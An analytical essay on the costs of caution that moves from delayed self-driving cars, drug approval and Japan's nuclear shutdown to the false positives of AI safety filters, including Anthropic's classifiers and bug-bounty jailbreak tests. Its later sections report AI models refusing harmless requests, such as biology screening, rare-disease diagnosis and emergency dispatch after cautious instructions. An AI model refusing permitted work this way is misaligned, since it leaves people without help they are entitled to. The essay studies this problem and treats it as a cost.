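Regulators can also guard against harm by keeping a product off the market until it is safer. People then lose the benefits they would have had in the meantime. This loss is hard to see because nobody can name the people who would have lived if a car or a drug had arrived a few years earlier. Some proposals for AI models also include waiting periods, but researchers have studied the losses from delay more closely for cars, drugs and nuclear power.

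### Launching early or late

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model, developed at the American research institute RAND, of deaths on American roads with and without automated cars. The model calculates deaths per year from the user's assumptions about how fast driving grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when automated cars go on sale, how quickly they spread, whether they lead people to travel more, and how safe they are at launch and later. It doesn't predict how quickly automated cars will spread or improve, so the accuracy of its results depends on the user's assumptions.

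Kalra and Groves used the model to compare rules that allow automated cars on the road once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that, across 500 scenarios, launching sooner saved more lives in the short run in most scenarios and in the long run in all of them. A RAND press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), estimates that the 10% rule would save thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30.

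The agreement among 500 scenarios is less impressive than it sounds, because they all come from the same model. RAND describes two of them in detail:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
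| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, mostly because an early launch has a 20-year head start in replacing human drivers. Part of RAND's argument is that self-driving cars improve faster once many people use them, since they gain more experience. This explains less of the difference. The late-launch cars become nearly perfect only about five years after the others, when few people would own one anyway.

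### A small version with invented figures

Leaving aside changes in how much people travel, the core of the calculation is

lives saved in a year = deaths with human drivers only × automated cars' share of miles × their safety advantage.

Suppose human drivers alone would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and automated cars are now 10% safer. After launch, the automated cars' share of miles rises by 2 percentage points a year. If their safety advantage grows by 10 points a year, in the fifth year they drive 10% of the miles and are 50% safer, which saves 40,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 2,000 lives. The advantage stops growing at 90%. The table gives the totals over 30 years.

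| Rule | Improvement per year | Growth in share per year after launch | Launch | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at 10% safer | 10 points | 2 points | Year 1 | 325,000 |
| Launch at 10% safer | 4 points | 2 points | Year 1 | 286,000 |
| Wait for 90% safer | 4 points | 2 points | Year 21 | 40,000 |
| Wait for 90% safer | 10 points | 2 points | Year 9 | 182,000 |
| Wait for 90% safer | 10 points | 4 points | Year 9 | 364,000 |

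If the cars improve by 10 points a year in general use but by only 4 points in testing, waiting saves 88% fewer lives than an early launch. If they improve by 10 points a year either way, waiting saves 44% fewer. The difference arises mainly because slower improvement in testing makes the wait longer. Even if the cars improve slowly after an early launch, it still saves 286,000 lives, because the cars have all 30 years to spread.

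The conclusion reverses in the last row, which assumes that buyers trust the safer cars more and adopt them twice as fast. Waiting then saves 12% more lives than launching at once. RAND's late-launch scenario also assumes that adoption speeds up, but by much less.

More driving can also easily cancel the early gains. If a car is 10% safer per mile and its owner drives 11% more as a result, the expected number of deaths stays about the same.

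### Backlash, fairness and catastrophe

A bad crash could turn the public against automated cars. Kalra acknowledged that a major backlash could stop the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. Kalra suggested that the right standard is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Suppose, using the invented figures, that a crash in the fifth year led to a permanent ban, so that the early launch saved only 4,400 lives. Suppose also that waiting until year 9 would remove this risk and save 182,000 lives. Waiting would then be the better choice if the chance of a ban after an early launch were above about 45%. For a wait until year 21, the chance would have to be above 89%. Both thresholds would be higher if the ban were temporary. A modest risk of backlash is therefore a weak reason for a long delay, unless safer cars would also spread faster.

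Adding up lives also hides who gains and who loses. The average human driver's record includes the crashes of drunk and distracted drivers. If a careful driver has half the average risk, switching to a car that is 10% safer than average raises that person's risk by 80%. Pedestrians face the new risk without having chosen it. A policy that saves 800 lives overall may prevent 1,000 deaths and cause 200 others, and the families of those 200 could reasonably object that regulators had allowed the cars too early. Their objection doesn't show that waiting is better, since the 1,000 people saved also have families, but the total alone isn't enough to decide the question.

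The model also leaves out catastrophes, such as a faulty update or a cyberattack that affects thousands of cars at once. Its inputs describe only gradual changes in average safety. A user could add a catastrophe as an average, though averaging is harder to defend for irreversible losses. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people would add 100 expected deaths a year. In the invented example, this is more than the 80 lives that an early launch saves in its first year, but far fewer than the 2,000 it saves in its fifth.

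### What driverless cars have achieved since

In 2017, critics doubted that the safety gains would occur. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes the group's founder, Harvey Rosenfield, who called the gains "simply speculation" and warned of new risks when automated and ordinary cars shared the road.

There is now a substantial record for one company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same places:

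| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about a third of them go unreported to the police, but doesn't do so for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags. The smallest improvement was in rear-end collisions, with 48% fewer injury crashes. Sudden or unexpected stops may be part of the reason.

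Waymo made these calculations itself, but other researchers can repeat them using crash reports that federal rules require. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. The figures imply that Waymo had about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and the 95% margin of error still leaves a reduction of roughly 85% or more.

The comparison is also limited because it includes no snow, doesn't adjust for the time of day, and uses all human drivers instead of only sober and attentive ones. Waymo has driven too few miles to support a conclusion about deaths. On American roads, very roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of human driving would lead to only about three deaths. Kalra and Groves's results are about deaths, so they haven't yet been tested directly.

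With that caveat, Waymo's cars are well past the 10% standard and, depending on the measure, near or above the 90% one. This is years earlier than in RAND's example. But adoption has hardly begun. All of Waymo's driverless miles add up to less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. A fairly small fleet was enough to reach a high standard, which weakens the argument that cars need widespread use to become very safe.

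Waymo's record doesn't show that testing alone would have been enough, because the company gained much of its experience by carrying passengers. Its published totals also don't measure how much the cars improved as a result, because each total combines many versions of the software. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes after about 220 million miles, and the figure was still 82% three months later.

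Waymo estimated that its cars, driving just over 4 million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that rate, keeping a fleet of that size off the road for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes. This estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about future improvement, but it applies only to cars as safe as Waymo's.

If a self-driving car were only slightly safer than a human driver, regulators would struggle to verify it. A company would need to drive at least 1.6 billion miles, about six times Waymo's total, to distinguish a 10% reduction in serious-injury crashes from chance, but only a few tens of millions of miles to detect a 95% reduction. A rule that required only a 10% reduction would therefore require regulators to approve cars before they could verify that the cars met it, while a stricter rule would be much easier to check.

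### How sure to be before approving a drug

Medical regulators face a similar choice. A larger trial makes them less likely to approve a useless drug, but patients wait longer for a useful one. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants a useless drug to have at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates what this false-approval rate should be to minimize harm to patients.

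In their model, *N* people have the disease. A trial gives the drug to *n* patients and a placebo or the existing treatment to another *n*. If the drug is useless, its side effects do *c*₁ of harm to each patient who takes it. The severity of the disease is *c*₂.

| | Drug doesn't work | Drug works |
|---|---|---|
| Harm during the trial | *n* × *c*₁ | 0.00004 × *n* × *N* × *c*₂ |
| Harm from a wrong decision | *N* × *c*₁, if approved | *N* × *c*₂, if rejected |

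The upper right cell shows the harm from delay. Adding 1,000 patients to each group in a trial does 4% as much harm as never approving a drug that works. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of the drugs work, then look for the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm.

They measure severity on a scale from 0 to 1, using American data on deaths and disability, and set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug. These are four of their 25 results:

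| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Under the model, regulators should approve a drug after its trial if the probability that it works exceeds *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), which is 9% for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% significance level is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the optimal significance level at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

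The exact rates depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one in five drugs for pancreatic cancer works, the best rate for a trial of the same size falls from 27.9% to about 14%. The model also assumes that a working drug would remove the whole burden of the disease. If it would remove only a tenth, the best rate is about 8%. Both figures are still well above 2.5%, so the case for a looser standard for the deadliest diseases holds under either change alone, but may not hold under both.

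A more fundamental criticism is that drug companies would react to a looser standard. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) examines when a company could profit from testing a drug it knows is useless. It assumes that the final stage of trials costs $50 million. If the drug has a 2.5% chance of approval, running the trial is profitable on average only if approval would bring in more than $2 billion. With a 27.9% chance, about $180 million is enough. If companies responded by submitting more useless drugs, the assumption that half of submitted drugs work would be wrong, and the looser standard would no longer be the best one. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models this reaction by letting companies, which know more about their drugs than the regulator does, decide whether to apply for approval.

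### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

The calculations for cars and drugs both rely on assumed benefits. Japan's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 let economists use death records instead to look for harm from caution. By May 2012 every Japanese reactor had stopped, and nearly all stayed shut for years. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel, and household electricity prices rose by as much as 38%.

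Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Prices rose at different times and by different amounts, partly because some regions had depended more on nuclear power. This let them separate the effect of prices from nationwide changes, such as campaigns to save energy. They proceeded in three steps:

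1. They estimated how households responded to prices. A 10% increase reduced electricity use by about 3%, with a delay of up to two months. Most homes in these cities use electricity for heating.
2. They estimated how cold weather affects deaths. One day below 0°C raised the death rate by about 0.7%, compared with a day at 15 to 19°C.
3. They tested whether cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive, and found that it did.

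They conclude that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate would mean more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. For comparison, they cite a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually cause 130 deaths.

An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), also cites an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and suggests that the shutdown "caused more harm than good". Including the evacuation brings the accident's total to 1,362 deaths, more than the 1,280 estimated from the shutdown in the 21 cities. The claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident therefore depends on extending the estimate to the rest of the country, where homes and winters may differ.

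The main problem is the choice of baseline. The comparison uses deaths from the accident, which the shutdown came too late to prevent, and leaves out the shutdown's benefit, a lower risk of another accident. Counting only deaths, losing 4,500 lives would be reasonable if the shutdown prevented more than three further accidents like Fukushima, or removed a 4.5% chance of one that would kill 100,000 people. The first seems very unlikely over four years. The second depends on how bad a nuclear accident in Japan could be and how safe the other reactors were, neither of which can be determined from death records.

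Some of the price increase may also have had other causes. Oil was expensive during these years, and prices rose by 15% even in the Chugoku region, where nuclear power had supplied only 3% of the electricity. The government could also have prevented some of the deaths caused by higher prices while keeping the reactors closed, by paying part of poorer and older people's winter bills.

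## How often AI safeguards block legitimate requests

A company can release an AI model to everyone with safeguards that block some requests, which is one option between unrestricted access and delay. Most users then lose little or nothing, but a few may be unable to do their work, so the loss researchers measure depends on whose requests they count.

### Where to set the threshold

A filter on an AI model is usually a separate, smaller model called a *classifier*. It scores each request or reply by how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Some filters update the score while the main model is writing, so they can stop a reply partway through.

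No threshold separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask nearly the same question. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With filter A, the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve centred on 4. Filter B separates the two better, so its curve for harmful requests is centred on 5.

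| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked (A or B) | Harmful requests missed by A | Harmful requests missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.28% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 30.9% | 6.7% |

Raising filter A's threshold from 2 to 3 cuts the number of harmless requests it blocks by 94%, but lets through seven times as many harmful ones. At a threshold of 3, filter B lets through a seventh as many harmful requests as filter A and blocks no more harmless ones.

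Signal detection theory has separate measures for these two kinds of change, which *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies to refusals. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a system refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, and let *z* convert a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2.

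A higher *d*′ means refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower *c* means the system refuses more requests of both kinds. In the example, *d*′ is 4 for filter A at every threshold and 5 for filter B. Raising A's threshold from 2 to 3 raises its *c* from 0 to 1.

AI models seem to differ a good deal in *c*. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refuse a larger share of harmful requests also tend to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. If the models differed mainly in how well they recognize harm, the correlation should be negative.

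Harmful requests are also rare. If 100 in a million requests are harmful, filter A with a threshold of 3 blocks 84 of them and about 1,350 harmless ones, so 94% of the requests it blocks are false positives. As with the needless takeovers in the two-by-two table for self-driving cars, this high share doesn't prove that the threshold is too strict, because that depends on how much harm the 84 would have done.

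### Refusals, blocks and weaker answers

*OR-Bench* (2024) is a collection of harmless prompts that look alarming. In one such prompt, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *OR-Bench* uses the common definition of over-refusal, in which a model declines to help even though a safe and plausible answer exists.

When a legitimate request fails, the company needs to know whether a filter blocked it or the model refused it, so that it can fix the right one. The difference doesn't matter to the user. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, recorded the two separately on the hardest part of OR-Bench. A filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Counting only the model's refusals would have missed nearly three quarters of the prompts that were blocked or refused.

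Two other losses don't appear in refusal rates. Filters use computing power on every request, including those they allow. Safety training can also make an answer less useful without turning it into a refusal, for instance when the model leaves out details the user needed.

### Anthropic's filters in 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures for two generations of a filter system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system is based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow or block. The rules might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many requests and replies of both kinds, which are used to train the filters. One filter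 checks the user's request and another checks the reply as the model writes it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters against 10,000 generated *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The filters reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computing required by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, they also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. This increase was not statistically significant.

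The best-known evidence of protection came from an earlier prototype. Participants in a bug-bounty program spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version. Anthropic put a later system online for a week. No one got past all eight questions for five days, and then four of 339 participants did, one of them using the same method for every question. The later version's 0.38-point increase in refusals therefore doesn't show how many harmless requests would be refused to get the prototype's level of resistance.

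### Escalating instead of refusing

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system so that an alarm from the first filter no longer blocks anything by itself. The new version works in three steps:

1. A *probe* monitors every exchange, meaning a request and its reply. It calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the main model produces anyway while writing, so it needs almost no extra computing.
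2. If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the request.
3. The system combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and blocks the exchange only if the result exceeds a second threshold.

In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the probe had blocked exchanges on its own at the same threshold, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

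Escalation also reduces computing. The cost per exchange is

cost of the first stage + share escalated × cost of the second stage.

In an intermediate version, the first stage was a small classifier that used a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of exchanges. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on every exchange. With a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of exchanges, the total is about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth as much, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

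For each of the four systems compared, the table shows how much computing the filters use relative to the older design and how many serious weaknesses testers found per million attempts.

| System | Computing | Weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One large classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
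| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The headline figures use different baselines. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. The drop is 32% compared with the older design in the table, at 0.073%. The often-quoted fortyfold reduction in compute is relative to the system in the table that uses the most compute, and the reduction is about 29-fold relative to the older design.

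Anthropic also estimates that the filter adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. That is plausible, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. But the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more computing, so part of any decline in the percentage could come from the choice of model.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused, some of which may have been harmful. By their definition, the false-positive rate on this traffic is at most about 0.05%. The figure leaves out refusals by Claude itself and comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which a new system normally runs alongside the existing one without affecting users.

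The evidence for better protection is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest. If the two were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the newest would still occur about 15% of the time. But nothing in the tests suggests that protection became worse, and the filters' computing overhead fell by more than 96% and refusals by about a third. A company that rejected such filters in 2025 because of the 23.7% overhead would have been rejecting only one design, since similar protection required far less computing a year later. Part of that saving came from newer, more efficient models rather than from escalation.

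### From one exchange to a long task

A rate of 0.05% means one block in 2,000 exchanges, which someone who asks a few questions a week might not meet for years. AI *agents*, which work on a task over many steps, can go through hundreds of exchanges in a day. If each exchange has probability *p* of a block, independently of the others, the chance of at least one block in *n* exchanges is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

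At the 2026 rate of *p* = 0.05%, the chance of at least one block is 1% for a task of 20 exchanges and 18% for a task of 400. At the 2025 rate of 0.38%, it would be 78% for 400 exchanges. Keeping it below 1% for 400 exchanges would require a rate of about 0.0025% per exchange, a twentieth of the 2026 rate. A block also does more damage in a long task, because an agent that stops at step 390 may waste hours of work, while a person in a chat can rephrase the question.

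Blocks are probably not independent, because a filter that blocks one question about a virus is likely to block the next one too. Suppose all the blocks fall on the 1% of tasks that involve dangerous biology. The rate within those tasks is then 5% per exchange, so a 400-exchange task is almost certain to be blocked at least once, and no other tasks are blocked. The average rate is still 0.05%, and only 1% of tasks are affected instead of 18%, but the people working on them can hardly use the model.

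### Ordinary requests and alarming ones

Measured rates of refusal range from almost zero to almost 100%, mostly because researchers send the models different requests.

| Requests | System | Refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | Anthropic's 2026 filter | 0.05%, filter only |
| 100,000 prompts from public chat logs | Three open-weight models | 2.3% to 4.3% |
| XSTest, an older set of harmless but alarming prompts | Six models | 0.4% to 2.8% |
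| Hardest part of OR-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 23.6%, filter and model |
| FalseReject, a newer set of the same kind | Six models | 15.2% to 45.2% |

The chat-log figures come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Some of those prompts may be harmful, so a perfect model's refusal rate would not be zero. Beam, the model the report introduces, complied less often with harmless requests on safety-related topics, but it had the lowest refusal rate of the three models on the chat logs, at 2.3%.

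A filter can block a small share of ordinary traffic and still block a large share of legitimate requests that sound dangerous. If 0.2% of ordinary requests resembled the hardest OR-Bench prompts, and a filter blocked 17.4% of those and nothing else, it would block 0.035% of requests overall. The rate on ordinary traffic is more useful for estimating how many requests a company blocks in total. The test sets are better for estimating how often people are blocked when their legitimate work sounds dangerous, but they overstate the loss for everyone else because their prompts were chosen to provoke refusals.

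The test sets also rely on someone's judgement of what is harmless. One of the hardest OR-Bench prompts is a request for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them. A company might block this deliberately as part of a safety margin, but OR-Bench would still count the refusal as an error. Model comparisons can also depend on the test set. *SSP-Bench* found a weak negative correlation between its own over-refusal scores and those from XSTest, so a model that looks cautious on one may look permissive on the other.

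Specialists can face much higher refusal rates than either kind of average. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked AI models to screen genetic designs for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless items. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the harmless items and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Refusing to assess the toxin items also failed the task, which was to identify them. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused nearly every case in a test of rare-disease diagnosis.

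### Several safeguards at once

Adding another filter can raise or lower the number of false positives, depending on how the company combines them. Suppose two independent filters each catch 95% of harmful requests and block 1% of harmless ones. If either can block a request alone, they catch 99.75% of the harmful requests and block 1.99% of the harmless ones. If both must agree to block a request, they catch 90.25% and block 0.01%. Anthropic's 2026 system lies between these two arrangements because it averages the scores of escalated exchanges.

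*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. Any one safeguard could block a request. Without safeguards, the model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When the safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one. With all seven in place, the system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. It also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench.

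The extra refusals came from combining two safeguards, neither of which had caused them alone. One added an instruction that encouraged the model to refuse, and the other sent the model several slightly altered copies of each request and took a majority vote.

Most of the safeguards added very little protection. The best single safeguard, a classifier, reduced the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3%, with false refusals at 26%. Adding the other six lowered the success rate by less than one more percentage point, which could be chance, and raised false refusals by 57 points.

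Modern filters around a modern model would probably do much better, so the 83% is not an estimate for current products. The experiment does show that testing safeguards separately can understate how much they block together. It is also another example of the denominator problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one filter to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but with that filter in place the system refused 26% of the harmless prompts, 18 percentage points more than the model alone.

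### Unequal losses across languages

In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), Yoon, Park and Ritter measured the quality of answers as well as refusals. They compared four open-weight models with copies that had lost most of their tendency to refuse. Both versions answered harmless prompts that sound alarming, in English and five other languages, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" in each language is how often the judge preferred the copy, with ties split evenly.

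For Google's Gemma-3, this rate averaged 17.5% in English and 36.8% in the other languages, a gap of 19.3 points. The gap was 10.9 points for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 for Llama-3.3. For Qwen3, the rate was 10.3 points higher in English. The results for only two of the four models clearly support Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that speakers of other languages consistently lose more.

They attribute the exception to weaker safety training outside English. That only partly explains Qwen3's results, because its rate of unsafe answers was 6.7% in both Thai and English, but its safety cost was 12.4 points lower in Thai.

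The term "safety cost" is also misleading. Two equally helpful versions would score 50%, so even outside English the judge usually preferred the original Gemma-3 to the copy. Removing the refusals may have damaged the copy in other ways. The measure is better suited to comparing languages than to estimating how much safety training reduces helpfulness in any one of them.

The gap for Gemma-3 fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points when Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length. On ordinary prompts it fell to 6.2 points, and the gap for Qwen2.5 disappeared. On the hardest OR-Bench prompts, most of the difference came from outright refusals. Gemma-3 refused 22% of them in English and 53% in Vietnamese. On the easier sets, refusals accounted for little of the difference, and the judge's preferences mostly reflected how practical and complete the answers were.

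### Agents that write software or send help

Safeguards seem to rarely interrupt ordinary programming, which seldom looks dangerous. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 731 ordinary software tasks. With five existing defences, no model refused a task on safety grounds. Wu and colleagues also tested their own defence, a page or two of security rules in the agent's standing instructions. With rules derived from known attacks, the models refused 0.11% to 0.14% of the tasks on average. A broad version of these rules reduced the success rate of harmful commands from 67% to 44%.

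Rules derived from an agent's past mistakes led to more refusals of legitimate tasks than rules based on attacks did, and the refusal rate reached 16.3% in the worst combination of model and rules. This is probably because attack-based rules name specific commands that legitimate tasks seldom contain, while rules based on mistakes describe broader warning signs. The rules also add up to 2,400 *tokens*, or word fragments, to the text that the model processes, which Wu and colleagues put at 2.4% to 12% of a ten-step session. If the company pays for the rules again at every step, the total over ten steps is up to 24,000 tokens.

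The experiment did not measure whether the agents could still complete the tasks. With one set of rules, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of malicious requests but failed to carry out 92.5% of them. If the rules made the model less competent instead of making it refuse, they could also make it fail at legitimate work, and the refusal rate would not show this.

In some jobs, refusing to act is itself dangerous. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tested agents that could dispatch emergency services and send public alerts in a simulation. Some scenarios were real emergencies, and others contained attempts to manipulate the agent. The researchers then instructed the agents not to act when in doubt and to refer the case to a person.

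| Model | Emergencies missed | With the cautious instruction | Successful attacks | With the cautious instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 65% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 100% | 3.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For Haiku, the percentages correspond to 11 more missed emergencies out of 40 and one fewer successful attack out of 112. The other two models were tested on only about nine emergencies each, so their percentages are very imprecise. Some of the "missed" emergencies may have reached a person, because the scoring does not always accept a referral as an adequate response. In those cases the loss would be a delay, and its seriousness would depend on how quickly someone read the referral.

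A more selective safeguard avoided most of this loss. It marked outside text as untrusted and referred a case to a person only when the text contained known signs of manipulation. With it, the three models missed 35%, 44.4% and 37.5% of emergencies, no more than without any safeguard. Many of the remaining misses had little to do with attacks. Even without the cautious instruction, Haiku missed 18% of the emergencies described in emergency call transcripts and 83% of those described in short disaster reports.

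## One AI model released with and without restrictions

To measure directly how much performance a system loses to a safeguard, researchers need two copies of the system that differ only in that safeguard. Companies rarely offer a product in both forms, but Anthropic has done so since June 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same AI model with different filters. Fable is on general sale, while only vetted organizations can use Mythos. Anthropic did the same for version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November, and has published scores for both forms on some of the same tests.

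Fable's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and *distillation*, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Mythos relaxes the filters for cybersecurity or biology, depending on the user.

### What happens to a flagged request

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older, less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), a process called *fallback*, and the app notifies the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that programmers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal instead, unless they have turned fallback on.

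The difference can be large. Let *f* be the share of tasks that the filters flag, *M* the main model's success rate on those tasks, and *O* the older model's success rate on them. Then

loss with refusal = *f* × *M*, and loss with fallback = *f* × (*M* − *O*).

Suppose the filters flag 10% of tasks, and the main model would succeed on 80% of these and the older model on 70%. Refusing the flagged tasks then lowers the overall success rate by 8 percentage points, while falling back to the older model lowers it by 1. Fallback helps much less when the main model can do things that the older one can't.

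The loss also grows if the company improves the main model but not the fallback model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, although Opus 5.5 is now available.

Fallback also slightly worsened the system's behaviour scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, because the older models misbehave a little more often than Fable does.

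### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Fable's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the safety margin and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In July, Anthropic described how it divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful for both attack and defence, and an exploit is a working method of attacking through a software flaw.

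| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's network by attacking it | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
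| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though the safety margin catches some |

A filter that stops a security firm's authorized attack on a client's network is working as designed, even though the firm's work is legitimate. If a false positive is an intervention on something the filter was not meant to stop, only blocks in the last row clearly qualify. Anthropic doesn't use the term consistently. In June and July it counted blocks in the safety margin as false positives, but the September system card defines false positives as uses that the filter "is not intended to block".

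At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This figure covers all four categories, as well as biology, chemistry and distillation. It is not a false-positive rate, because it includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. The share of sessions with a mistaken block could be close to 5% or far below it.

The 5% rate per session also cannot be compared with the 0.05% for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which is a share of exchanges. If triggers are independent, a 5% rate per session corresponds to about 0.26% per exchange for sessions of 20 exchanges, and 0.05% for sessions of 100.

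### Independent tests in June

Outside testers triggered the filters more often, mainly because their tests contain a lot of science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects their results. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, Fable refused about 35%. These rates are consistent with Anthropic's figure because they cover different requests and count tasks instead of sessions.

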